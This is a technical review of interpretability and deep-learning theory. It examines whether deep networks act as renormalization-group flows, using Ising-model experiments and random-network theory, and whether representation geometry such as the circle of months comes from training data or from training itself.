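Both models have the same loss, so Katta assumes they have learned the same F features. Model B has to pack them twice as tightly. According to compressed sensing, tighter packing requires rarer features. But a feature's rarity depends on the data, and both models saw the same data, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

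The step about rarity doesn't follow. If each feature is active with probability p, the minimum width from compressed sensing amounts to a maximum for n/m, the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{n}{m} \lesssim \frac{1}{p\,\ln(1/p)}$$

Katta gives an equation for this limit. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, the limit is about 145 features per dimension, ignoring a constant. Model A could therefore have 10 features per dimension and model B 20, with the same features in both. There is a contradiction only if model A is already near the limit. In Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model with strong superposition, tighter packing also increases interference and loss, even if the features stay equally rare.

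The table also assigns each feature to a single layer, but the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. If every layer had to hold all F features, model A would have F/d features per dimension and model B would have F/(2d), so the wider model would be less crowded.

Equal loss doesn't imply equal features either. In Liu and Gore's formula, one part of the loss comes from interference and falls with width, and another part falls with depth. Suppose model A has 6 units of loss from interference and 1 from limited depth. Model B, with twice the width and a quarter of the layers, has 3 units from interference and 4 from limited depth, so both have a total loss of 7.

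Katta suggests this could be resolved if the number of features per layer grows with the square of the width, which would give both models room for about d²ℓ features in total. Katta thought this would need a completely new compression scheme, but Adler and Shavit's later limit on computation in superposition has nearly this form, about m² features for m neurons. If networks reach the limit on computing features before the limit on storing them, both models have room for the same number of features. Nobody has shown that trained networks come close to Adler and Shavit's limit.

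The premise that equally good models learn identical features is also too strong. GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seeds share few neurons, and Chughtai's networks learned different features for the same task. Researchers could test a weaker version of the premise by training two models of Katta's shapes on the same text, fitting several SAEs to each, and checking whether SAE dictionaries from different models agree less than those from the same model.

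## Is a deep network a renormalization group flow?

Physicists use the renormalization group (RG) to explain universality, the shared large-scale behaviour of systems that differ in detail. RG tracks how the description of a system changes as physicists average out fine detail. Deep networks seem to do something similar. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole objects, and the exact pixels matter less with each layer. If the resemblance were exact, physicists' tools for calculating large-scale behaviour might work on trained networks.

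### Summing over every second spin

The simplest worked example is the Ising chain, a model of a magnet in one dimension. Each site i has a spin sᵢ that is either +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + s_3s_4 + \dots)}$$

K is the coupling strength between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature. A larger K makes neighbours more likely to agree.

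Suppose we only care about every second spin. We can remove the others by adding up the probabilities for both of their values. A spin s with neighbours a and b contributes

$$\sum_{s=\pm1} e^{Ks(a+b)} = \begin{cases} 2\cosh 2K & \text{if } a=b\\ 2 & \text{if } a\neq b\end{cases}$$

This favours agreement between a and b, just as a direct coupling K′ between them would. To match A·e^(K′ab) for some constant A, we need A·e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A·e^(−K′) = 2. Dividing one by the other gives

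$$K' = \tfrac12 \ln\cosh 2K$$

So the remaining spins form another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If K is 1, K′ is about 0.66, and further steps give 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The formula is equivalent to tanh K′ = tanh² K. In an Ising chain, tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, and tanh² K is the average product of two spins two sites apart. Each step therefore leaves the correlations between the surviving spins exactly unchanged.

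Physicists call this sequence of couplings a flow. It has two fixed points, where a step leaves K unchanged. At K = 0 all the spins are random and independent, and at infinite K they all agree. Any finite K shrinks toward zero, but slowly when K is large. Starting from K = 10, the first step gives 9.65. At large enough scales, every chain above zero temperature looks random, so the chain has no phase transition there.

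A two-dimensional grid of spins has a critical coupling at K = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.441. If K is smaller, the grid looks more random after each RG step, and if K is larger, it looks more ordered. At the critical value, the grid has clusters of all sizes and looks statistically the same after every step. The calculation usually needs approximations, because removing spins creates new couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four.

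Near the critical point, a small deviation from the critical temperature roughly doubles each time the length of the blocks doubles. A quantity that grows in this way is called relevant, one that shrinks with each step is called irrelevant, and one that stays the same is called marginal. Most details of a material are irrelevant, which explains universality. For example, the critical temperature is 2.27 on a square grid and 3.64 on a triangular one (in units of the coupling), but on both grids the magnetisation falls to zero as the 1/8 power of the distance from the critical temperature. That power is a critical exponent, and systems with the same critical exponents belong to the same universality class.

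### The 2014 mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, claimed an exact correspondence between two existing procedures, one from renormalization and one from deep learning.

The first is an approximate form of RG from the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Let v be the original spins and H(v) their energy, so that the probability of v is proportional to e^(−H(v)). Kadanoff introduces a smaller set of new spins, h, and a function T(v,h) that couples them to the old ones. The energy H′ of the new spins is then given by

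$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}$$

In the chain above, e^T is 1 if each new spin equals the old spin it stands for, and 0 otherwise. Usually no exact T is practical, so physicists pick a T with adjustable parameters and tune it until the new system has nearly the same free energy as the old one. (The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations.) The step is exact if, for every v,

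$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1$$

The second procedure trains a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer network that researchers once stacked to build deep networks. It has visible units v for the data and hidden units h, all with values of ±1, and assigns them the probability

$$p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}, \qquad E(v,h) = \sum_j b_jh_j + \sum_{i,j} v_iw_{ij}h_j + \sum_i c_iv_i$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts b, w and c to bring the machine's distribution over v close to that of the data. It does so by lowering the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The hidden units then serve as data for the next RBM in the stack.

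Mehta and Schwab link the two by defining

$$T(v,h) = -E(v,h) + H(v)$$

If we substitute this into Kadanoff's formula, H(v) cancels:

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{-E(v,h)} = Z\,p(h)$$

So the energy of the coarse-grained spins is the same, apart from a constant, as the energy that describes the RBM's hidden units.

### What is exact about it

The last equation is exact, but it holds for any weights, including random ones, because H(v) cancels for any E. Mehta and Schwab note that the correspondence doesn't depend on the form of E.

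The conditions for an exact result also match. If the sum of e^T over h is 1, then the sum of e^(−E) over h is e^(−H(v)), so the RBM reproduces the data distribution exactly. When the result is not exact, the procedures differ, because variational renormalization minimises a difference in free energy and RBM training minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

However, Kadanoff's condition doesn't guarantee that the new spins summarise the old ones. Suppose we set M hidden spins by tossing fair coins, without looking at the visible spins. Then e^T is 2^−M for every v and h, so its sum over h is 1 and the free energy is preserved exactly. This counts as a perfect RG step under the condition, although h contains no information about v. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, make this objection with a more general construction, in which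 hidden and visible units are statistically independent but still satisfy the equations of the mapping. They conclude that the mapping shows only that some aspects of RBM learning are consistent with RG.

Real RG also requires a T that keeps large-scale information and discards the rest, but the equations don't include this requirement. In physics, a person chooses such a T. Experiments are needed to determine whether training an RBM produces one too.

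### The objection and the reply

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), dispute the connection on other grounds. An early version called the mapping invalid and offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in a comment that this objection misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and that the counterexample was compatible with the mapping. The algebra above supports Schwab and Mehta on the narrow point, since the mapping follows from the definition of T. The renormalization section of the final version omits the counterexample and makes a broader objection.

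They argue that the renormalization group extracts features for a purpose someone has already specified. To predict whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid, we can replace the positions and momenta of some 10²³ particles with the temperature, which is a good summary because the question is about burns. A restricted Boltzmann machine, by contrast, trains without labels or a task, so nothing in its training specifies that it should keep large-scale features. If the task were to identify which camera took a photo from its pixel noise, averaging blocks of pixels would destroy the relevant information first.

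To show what RG can do for a classifier, Lin and colleagues describe a toy model of images. The brightness φ at each point is random, with energy

$$H = \int \sum_{i\ge 0} y_i\,\big(\nabla^{i}\phi\big)^2\, d^2r$$

where ∇ⁱφ is the brightness differentiated i times, so the first term is just y₀φ². Each class of images has its own values of y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. Suppose we replace every block of b × b pixels with its average, suitably rescaled. The energy keeps its form, but each parameter changes to

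$$y_i' = b^{\,2-2i}\,y_i$$

With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged, divides y₂ by 4 and divides y₃ by 16. After a few steps only y₀ and y₁ matter, so a small network can tell the classes apart if they differ in those two parameters. If they differ only in y₃, averaging makes them nearly indistinguishable.

Mehta and Schwab had made part of this concession in 2014, writing that the task determines what is relevant in classification and that they were concerned only with unsupervised learning. Lin and colleagues also mention an exception to their argument, a method for approximating quantum states whose structure produces an RG flow without supervision. For most networks, they think whether to call a procedure renormalization is "ultimately a matter of semantics" unless ideas such as fixed points lead to concrete insights about learning.

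### Ising-trained machines against real RG steps

The Ising model is a good test case because physicists know its exact large-scale behaviour. Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of RBMs with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40 × 40 grids of spins slightly above the critical temperature. Each hidden unit ended up connected mainly to a compact patch of spins, even though the network was given no information about which spins were neighbours. The patches grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's picture of blocks of spins. The network could also reconstruct the rough outlines of individual grids from the 25 top units.

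This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. At the coupling they used, 0.408, correlations between spins fade over about seven sites, and a training penalty kept the number of connections small. A unit with only a few connections can capture the most information about the data by connecting to neighbouring spins, because they vary together. We would therefore expect many sparse compression methods to produce patches, whether or not they otherwise resemble RG.

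De Mello Koch and colleagues compared RBMs with real RG steps more closely. They twice averaged 2 × 2 blocks of spins, starting from a 32 × 32 grid, and mapped how strongly each final averaged spin correlated with each original one. The maps showed a bright patch around the averaged spin's location. A stack of two RBMs with the same numbers of units (1,024, 256 and 64) gave similar patches. A single RBM that went straight from 1,024 units to 64 did too, so the patches aren't evidence that each layer performs one RG step.

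Their test of temperature is more demanding. They trained a separate network on labelled examples to estimate the temperature of a grid. After one, two and three real averaging steps, its estimates were about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, which fits their rule of thumb that each step should double the temperature. For inputs at temperatures of 2 and 2.269, a stack of three RBMs raised the estimated temperature sharply in the first step and left it unchanged in the second. For an input at 2.7, the estimate fell between the second and third layers.

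The rule of thumb is too simple, because RG doubles the distance from the critical temperature rather than the temperature itself. The RBMs fit the correct rule even less well. Under that rule, a grid at the critical temperature of 2.269 should stay there, and one at 2 should flow towards zero as it looks more ordered, but the RBMs sent both to high temperatures.

### A flow in the wrong direction

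A trained RBM can also generate a different kind of flow. We feed it a grid, compute the hidden units, use them to rebuild the grid, and repeat. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained RBMs on 10 × 10 grids at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, then followed the temperature of the rebuilt grids. The results depended on the training data and the number of hidden units:

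| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Where the temperature goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 100 or fewer | Towards the critical value, 2.27 |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | Past the critical value to high temperatures |
| 4 to 6 only | 64 or 225 | To high temperatures |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | To low temperatures |

In the first row, grids approached the critical temperature whether they started at temperature 0 or 6. Under RG, by contrast, any small deviation from the critical temperature grows. Iso and colleagues saw the same flow toward the critical temperature when they left the two temperatures closest to it out of the training data. They conjecture that critical grids, which have clusters of all sizes, contain features of every temperature, so these grids remain stable when a machine that has learned all those features repeatedly reconstructs them.

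The RBM keeps 100 spins throughout, so it does no coarse-graining. The end point also depends on the training temperatures, whereas the fixed points of an RG flow depend only on the system and the averaging procedure.

De Mello Koch and colleagues checked whether the grids at the end of this flow are critical. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls with distance r as r^(−2Δ), with Δ = 1/8. The rebuilt grids gave values of Δ on either side of 1/8 for flows just below and just above the critical temperature. A second quantity measures how well each spin agrees with its four neighbours, and its correlation should follow the same formula with Δ = 1. Real Ising grids of the same size gave 1.02, but the estimates from the rebuilt grids did not converge. This second correlation falls much faster with distance, so it tests finer detail. The RBM had therefore learned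 the largest patterns but not the smaller ones.

*Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) offers theoretical support for the link. It claims to prove that training a network on the one-dimensional Ising chain drives a coupling to zero, as RG does. But zero coupling means the spins are random and independent, and any process that gradually destroys correlations ends in that state. To show that training performs RG, the proof would have to show that training also reproduces RG's intermediate couplings, for instance from 1 to 0.66 to 0.35.

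### Does depth help near the critical point?

If each layer performed an RG step, extra layers should help most on data with structure at many scales. Morningstar and Melko (2017), in *Deep Learning the Ising Model Near Criticality*, tested this on 8 × 8 grids. They trained RBMs, which have one hidden layer, and three kinds of network with two hidden layers. Each network generated 10,000 new grids, and they compared the average energy and heat capacity of these grids with the correct values. The heat capacity measures how much the energy fluctuates and is hardest to reproduce near the critical temperature.

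A single hidden layer of 32 units reproduced the heat capacity better than two layers of 16 (the same number of units) or two layers of 24 (about the same number of weights). When the first hidden layer had 24 units, adding a second layer of any size made no systematic difference. Across all the networks, accuracy depended almost entirely on the width of the first hidden layer.

Halving the grid's side three times leaves a single site, so extra layers had few scales to separate. The test also measures how well a network generates whole grids, including the fine detail that RG would discard. Still, the RG account should have worked best on this kind of data. Morningstar and Melko suggest that, although physicists can analyse the Ising model scale by scale, its simple local couplings give a deep network no hierarchy of features to exploit. Photographs and text may have such a hierarchy.

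### Depth as a flow in random networks

Later theorists have used RG without claiming that a trained network coarse-grains its input. Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida's book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), based on research with Boris Hanin, follows the statistics of a network's activations from layer to layer, starting with random weights.

Take a network with n neurons per layer, ReLU activations and random weights of variance C/n. Let q be the average squared input to a layer's neurons. The ReLU removes the negative half of these inputs, so in a wide network the next layer has

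$$q' = \frac{C}{2}\,q$$

If C is 2, q stays the same from layer to layer. Over 50 layers, q grows 117-fold if C is 2.2 and shrinks to 0.5 per cent of its starting value if C is 1.8. So C = 2 is a critical point in much the same sense as a critical temperature, and a deep network has to start with C close to 2 to train well.

This part of the theory also has universality classes. For tanh, another common activation function, the critical value is C = 1, and the recursion for small q is q′ ≈ q − 2q², so q is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers. For sine, q′ ≈ q − q², so q is about 1/ℓ. In both cases q follows a power law with an exponent of −1, though the constants differ, while for a ReLU q stays constant. Theorists can derive these exponents from the shape of the activation function, as they use RG to derive exponents for magnets.

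For networks of finite width, the theory predicts how much q varies from one random set of weights to another. In a critical ReLU network, each layer multiplies q by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5/n. After L layers, the relative variance of q is about 5L/n, as long as this is small. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and one with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons both have a relative variance of about 0.05. The variance depends on the ratio of depth to width, which also controls how far the network departs from the much simpler behaviour of infinitely wide networks.

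Some of these predictions are useful in practice, though RG is not their only source. Kaiming He and others at Microsoft had derived the rule C = 2 in 2015 with a simple variance calculation. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2017), Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used a related theory to calculate how many layers a difference between two inputs can survive, and found that networks could train only up to a depth set by this number. Their calculation treats depth as a flow and made a successful prediction about real networks, but it describes a network before training. The recursion works because all the layers follow the same random rule, as successive RG steps do, but training gives each layer its own weights. The book also covers training, but through an expansion in the ratio of depth to width, which is reliable only when that ratio is small.

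### Averaging out what a network can't learn

Another approach follows the physicist Kenneth Wilson, whose version of RG averages over the shortest wavelengths first. Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson, Anindita Maiti and Zohar Ringel applied it in 2024 to Gaussian processes. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Its output is a sum of fixed patterns, each with a random strength of variance λ. Given N training examples with noise of variance σ², the network learns roughly this fraction of a pattern:

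$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/N}$$

With N = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, the network learns 99.9 per cent of a pattern with λ = 0.1, but only 1 per cent of one with λ = 0.000001. If there are 100,000 of these smaller patterns, their total variance is 0.1. Since the network can hardly learn any of them, they act like extra noise. We can drop them and raise σ² from 0.1 to 0.2, and the predictions for the large patterns stay nearly the same. Repeating this from the smallest patterns upwards raises σ² step by step, which gives a flow of the noise level.

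This version replaces physical length with learnability. The large patterns play the role of long wavelengths, and the amount of training data determines where the averaging stops. Unlike the 2014 mapping, this version gives "irrelevant" a precise meaning for a network. But theorists had already found similar formulas for the extra noise by other methods, so the test of the approach is whether it gives new results when the network is no longer a Gaussian process and the patterns interact.

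*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) extends the programme to scaling laws and to universality in learning. The attraction is easy to see in the Gaussian case. If the variances fall as a power of rank, λ ∝ k^−(1+a), then removing the smallest patterns leaves a system of the same form, much as removing spins from a chain leaves another chain. With a fixed noise level, the network learns patterns up to a rank proportional to N^(1/(1+a)), and its error falls as

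$$N^{-a/(1+a)}$$

For a = 1, that is one over the square root of N. The exponent depends on a, so datasets with different values of a give different exponents even if the networks are identical.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) draws on the RG literature to propose methods for interpreting networks. RG could help researchers calculate how fast a discarded detail loses its influence. In Lin and colleagues' image model, for example, y₂ falls to 1/64 of its value after three steps with b = 2, so we can bound the error from ignoring it. Current sparse autoencoder dictionaries come with no such bound on the effect of what their reconstructions leave out. To get one for a language model, researchers would first need an equivalent of b.

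### Scale and exponents

RG requires a measure of scale, and researchers haven't agreed on one for neural networks. In the Ising experiments, scale is the distance between spins. In Roberts and Yaida's theory it is the number of layers, and in the Gaussian-process theory it is how easily a pattern can be learned. Text has no obvious equivalent of grid spacing, because a word can depend on a word thousands of tokens earlier, and a broad topic can depend on a single name. A transformer's residual stream also has the same width at every layer, so the architecture doesn't force it to discard detail the way block averaging does. Mehta and Schwab raised a related concern in 2014, noting that physicists usually apply RG to systems with many symmetries, while the data in deep learning often have little symmetry of this kind.

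The other gap is in critical exponents. For magnets, theorists calculate an exponent such as 1/8 from the fixed point, and experimenters then measure it in materials with quite different atoms. The equivalent for trained networks would be to calculate an exponent from a fixed point and then measure the same value in several architectures, without fitting it separately to each. Trained networks do follow power laws, such as the fall in a language model's loss with size, but many mechanisms produce power laws, so they aren't enough to indicate a fixed point. Independently trained models also resemble each other, but they have usually learned from similar data, so the resemblance isn't universality in the physicists' sense.

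## Do the regularities come from the data or from training?

Independently trained models could resemble each other because they share training text, because engineers build and train them in similar ways, or for both reasons. To separate these causes, researchers can change the data while keeping the network and its training the same, or change the network or its training while keeping the data the same. They can also examine a network before training, since any pattern already present wasn't learned.

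The task matters too, because a network can form a pattern that suits what it has to compute even when that pattern is absent from its inputs.

### Twelve months in a ring

Language models represent the months as points around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a 2026 paper by Dhruva Karkada and four co-authors, traces the circle to word counts. January appears near February more often than near July. The theory assumes that only the interval matters, so February and March co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as September and October:

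$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\tilde C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

This is translation symmetry, meaning that moving both words the same distance along the calendar changes nothing. The table M*, whose leading eigenvectors give the word vectors, therefore has the same symmetry.

For the months, M* becomes a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place. In an invented example, a month's entry with itself is 1 and the entries halve with each month of distance, so January's row is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031, 0.016, and then back up from 0.031 to 0.5 for December.

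Number the months j = 0 to 11, write c(Δ) for the entry at distance Δ, and test whether the pattern cos(30°·j) is an eigenvector. Multiplying the row for month j by this pattern gives

$$\sum_{\Delta} c(\Delta)\cos\big(30^\circ (j+\Delta)\big) = \cos(30^\circ j)\,\sum_{\Delta} c(\Delta)\cos(30^\circ\Delta)$$

The sine terms cancel because c is the same in both directions. The result is the original pattern times a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector, and the sine is one too, with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works for waves that complete n cycles a year:

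| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The pattern with zero cycles gives every month the same number, so it disappears when we subtract the average month. The largest remaining pair is the cosine and sine that go round once a year. Month j therefore has the leading coordinates

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\times 1.98}{12}}\;\big(\cos 30^\circ j,\ \sin 30^\circ j\big)$$

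which is a circle of radius 0.575 with the months in calendar order. In this example the circle accounts for 44 per cent of the variation among the twelve vectors, and the waves with two cycles account for another 22 per cent.

The general formula for S evenly spaced words on a ring, with positions x between −1 and 1, is

$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{S}}\,\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos \pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin \pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\pi x_i,\ \dots\big)$$

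If there are many words and their co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a constant σ, the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). Once σ is fitted, it determines the relative sizes of all the waves.

### Wikipedia and Gemma

In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the month entries of M* are close to circulant and follow an exponential curve, except for each month's entry with itself. That exception adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change their order.

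Karkada's team compared the predicted shape with word vectors built from the Wikipedia counts and with the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B, recorded after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months lie in order around a loop in both. The theory also explains why the loop looks like a saddle in three dimensions: the third component is a wave with two cycles.

The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well but usually gets their absolute size wrong. Its simple version assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative ones as positive. The proofs also cover only word vectors, whereas a language model can use context. For example, the word vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion persists through all the layers if the prompt is the bare word, but it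 fades from layer to layer if the rest of the prompt makes clear that May is a month.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, again made of waves. The curve for years in Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, where a large number of articles breaks the symmetry. A linear probe can still read the year by adding up waves to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and each extra wave makes the reading more precise. So Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for dates and places can work even if the model doesn't store them along straight axes.

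### Deleting the months

The theory so far depends on how often months occur near each other. To see what happens without those co-occurrences, the researchers set the table entry for every pair of months to its chance value, which changed 144 of 625 million entries. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers per word, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the month vectors even came close to the deleted values. The paper's abstract describes the experiment differently, as removing all sentences that mention two months.

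The explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many other words. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter, and "beach" in texts about summer. Suppose that word i has a peak season tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

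$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + \tilde K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where K̃ depends only on the gap between the two seasons. The symmetry then follows from the hidden variable, without being assumed, and it covers every seasonal word.

We can extend the invented example to 1,200 seasonal words, 100 for each month, including the month's own name. All the eigenvalues become 100 times larger, so the circle's eigenvalue is 198. Each word's coordinate in an eigenvector is a weighted sum of all the words' coordinates, and the twelve month names contribute 1.98 parts in 198, or 1 per cent, of the sum for "January". Deleting that contribution shrinks the circle of months by about 1 per cent without changing its shape.

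Karkada's team tested this by factorising a small table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the month pairs still deleted. The months came out in the right order. They did not when the team replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. The team had chosen the seasonal words for their affinity with the month vectors, so the test shows that such words are sufficient to recover the order, but not how strongly a typical word is associated with a season.

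The limited number of dimensions also matters. In the theory, vectors long enough to reproduce the whole edited table would reproduce the deletions too. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns, which hundreds of words share. Korchinski and colleagues give the same explanation for why analogies survive the removal of their word pairs. A model that combines a season with yes-or-no attributes produces circles and parallelograms in separate sets of dimensions.

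None of this involved retraining a language model on edited text. Removing whole sentences would be a harder test, because it would also remove some of the seasonal words around the months.

### Same text, different widths

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder from the toy model of superposition on correlated features. Elhage and colleagues had tried simple correlations in 2022 and found that correlated features tended to take perpendicular directions, or similar directions if there were too few dimensions, and that two of them sometimes merged.

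In the first test, twelve features had the correlations of the calendar months, and the number of dimensions, m, varied:

| Dimensions | Arrangement learned with a ReLU |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | A circle, as in a network without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs of features in opposite directions |
| 12 | Each feature in its own direction |

The data were the same in every row. Six dimensions are just enough to give each opposite pair its own dimension, and with six or more the network uses the ReLU to remove interference instead of following the correlations.

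In the narrow networks, interference between features helps. With two dimensions, the dot product between the vectors for months i and j is (1/6)·cos(30°(i − j)), so a month's own signal supplies only a sixth of its output. If activity rises and falls smoothly over the year, the other eleven months supply the remaining five-sixths. Weight decay also favours this arrangement because it needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve vectors add up to 2, compared with about 12 if every feature keeps a vector of length 1.

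Prieto and colleagues then trained on real text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia, so the true features were known. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" on its own was read back at only 0.2 of its true strength, but words like "December" in the same text usually raised the reading. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Christmas".

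As the network widened, the vectors for the months moved to right angles with one another, while those for Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement. Clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and clear again at 800 with weight decay. These clusters were judged by eye from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate them. However, the circle also appeared in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. The text statistics therefore determine which circle a network can form, but whether it forms one depends on its width and weight decay.

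### Circles the inputs don't contain

A network that learns addition modulo 113, where 112 + 1 is 0, also arranges the numbers in circles. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on data in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated. They also trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities then predicted the locations of the rest with an R² of 0.98.

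The calculation depends on these structures. On the map task, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions. On addition, accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept only the directions that encode the sines and cosines, and to 3 per cent when they removed only those.

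So a circle isn't evidence of cyclic word counts. The circle of months in a language model could have both causes, since models also have to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. But the correct answers in both tasks do have the structure of a ring or a map, so even here the shape comes from outside the network, from the relation between inputs and outputs, which a table of input co-occurrences leaves out.

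### What a hidden layer adds

In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out when a network learns each part of such a relation. They studied linear networks that learn which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. This relation splits into patterns of different strengths. Broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, are stronger than fine ones, such as between two birds.

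Let s be the strength of a pattern in the data and a its strength in the network. With no hidden layer, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally common, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = s - a$$

so every pattern covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time. With one hidden layer and small, balanced starting weights, the equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

which gives the same S-shaped growth as for word vectors. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 reaches half its final size at t = 1.9, and a pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.5. The network learns broad categories first and then splits them, although the data are the same in both cases. The data fix the ranking of the patterns, and the hidden layer turns the ranking into a sequence.

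Karkada's team point out that Saxe and colleagues' linear networks also form a circular hidden representation if the artificial data come from a ring. In the month example, the circle's eigenvalue is about twice that of the next waves, so a network stopped early in training would have the circle but not the saddle.

### How often a fact appears

For language models, changing the data usually means retraining at great expense. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, instead used the natural variation between facts. They took 24 relations, such as country to largest city, and fitted a linear map for each one, from the activation for the subject to the activation that produces the answer:

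$$o \approx W s + b$$

The matrix W is the average, over eight examples, of how the output changes when the subject's activation changes slightly. The test uses the map to edit a subject's activation so that the model will give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. The score is the share of edits that produce the intended answer.

In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the score correlated more strongly with how often subject and object appear together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average scores passed 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. The threshold held at all stages of training, so how often a model had seen the pairs mattered more than how long it had trained. The smaller OLMo needed more co-occurrences,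 which suggests that model size matters too, though three models are too few to establish that.

OLMo 7B can recall which constellation a star belongs to without storing these facts in one consistent linear form. When given examples, it named the constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the linear map worked for only 44 per cent of edits. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

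Linear maps can also be used to estimate how often terms appear in the training data. A regression trained on OLMo's linear maps estimated how often an object appears in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 42 per cent using the model's probabilities. For pairs of terms, it improved much less on a simple guess.

Frequency may not be the cause, because common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as regularity. A direct test would be to add training text that pairs companies with their chief executives, then check whether a linear map appears once the count passes the threshold.

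### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

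To score each latent, a language model read passages where the latent was active, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the control scored close to that. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the random copies scored about as well as the trained model.

SAEs probably find interpretable latents in random networks because text is already sparse. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, because the same token always has the same input embedding. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "cat", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve this structure or also add to it.

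Training changes how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained models and stayed low in the random copies. But the noise control also had high entropy, so a latent with high entropy counts as abstract only if someone can also describe it.

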